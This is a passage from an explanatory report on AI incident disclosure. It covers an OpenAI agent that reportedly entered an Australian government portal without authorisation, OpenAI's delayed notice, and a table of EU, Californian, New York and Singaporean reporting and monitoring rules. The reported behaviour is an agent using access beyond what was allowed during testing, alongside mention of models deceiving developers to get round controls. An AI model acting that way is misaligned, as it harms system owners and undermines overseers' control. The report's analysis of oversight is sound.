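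Better monitoring would not have helped during the next 29, because OpenAI already had the context and the authority to act on it. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】澳洲總理：OpenAI智能體侵入政府網站，三個月後OpenAI才告知* (2026), OpenAI said it spent the time verifying the facts and establishing what information was involved. Some checking was reasonable, since a false report would have wasted the government's time. But anyone else might have found the portal's weakness, and Services Australia, which runs the portal, could not repair it without knowing about it. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later.

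The email went to an address where the public can report security problems. Staff opened it almost 36 hours later, during a daily inbox check, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. So the government also lacked a trigger to send any report of an AI agent inside a public system straight to someone senior.

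OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that an alarm now goes off if a model under test uses the internet in an unexpected way. He said this had let the company tell the state of New South Wales about another unauthorised access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). That is much faster than 29 days, but it is one case and the 48-hour figure comes from OpenAI.

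### What the law requires in December 2026

The new AI laws concentrate on high-risk uses and the largest models, so they would not require the shop, or most other users of agents, to report such events. Older laws may still apply. If the refund agent sent a European customer's address to a stranger, the EU's data protection law would normally require the shop to tell the authorities within 72 hours.

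| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it asks for | What it leaves to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Logs, monitoring, and reports of serious incidents within 15 days at most | Which signals to use, at what thresholds, and who reviews them |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | How to detect an incident |
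| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The developer's own risk thresholds, which large developers must publish |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Reports within 72 hours | Much the same as in California |
| US bank guidance on model risk | Revised in April 2026; not binding | Continuing monitoring and independent challenge of conventional models | Nearly everything about agents, which it excludes along with generative AI |
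| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary | Continuous monitoring, alert thresholds, and human approval of high-stakes actions | Where to set the thresholds |

The EU AI Act has the most detailed monitoring requirements. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and both the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it, must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The provider must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance after sale.

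Serious incidents under the Act include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within ten days if someone has died and two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread breach. The first report may be incomplete, but the provider must not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause before telling the authorities, which limits quick repairs. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders similarly preserved the server's storage before they rebuilt it.

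The EU's code for general-purpose models gives companies two days to report an incident involving critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Reports go to the EU's AI Office, so the code would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia. But under a similar five-day limit, OpenAI's first report on the Medicare access would have been due by 17 August, 24 days before it sent the email.

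Such a limit would not have applied to the first 54 days, because these periods begin only when the firm knows about the incident. A deadline without a duty to monitor gives a firm some reason not to look for incidents. The EU AI Act imposes both for high-risk systems, but the provider still chooses what to measure.

Firms also make the first judgement about whether an event counts. SB 53 covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and stolen model weights or loss of control if they lead to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack caused no known injuries, and it took place during a test designed to measure hacking skill, not deception of OpenAI. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the law covers it. The shop's trigger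 avoids such arguments by using a number.

Singapore's framework comes closest to describing a trigger. It suggests that firms match the response to the alert's severity, so that staff look at minor alerts on a schedule, while serious ones halt the agent until someone has assessed it. The framework is guidance, so firms are not legally required to follow it.

Australia may go further. On 10 November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review that followed the Medicare case. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) explains that the review only asks officials to consider reporting deadlines and creates no duty or start date, contrary to Infobae's report that immediate disclosure would become compulsory. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, and OpenAI has told parliament it would support mandatory disclosure.
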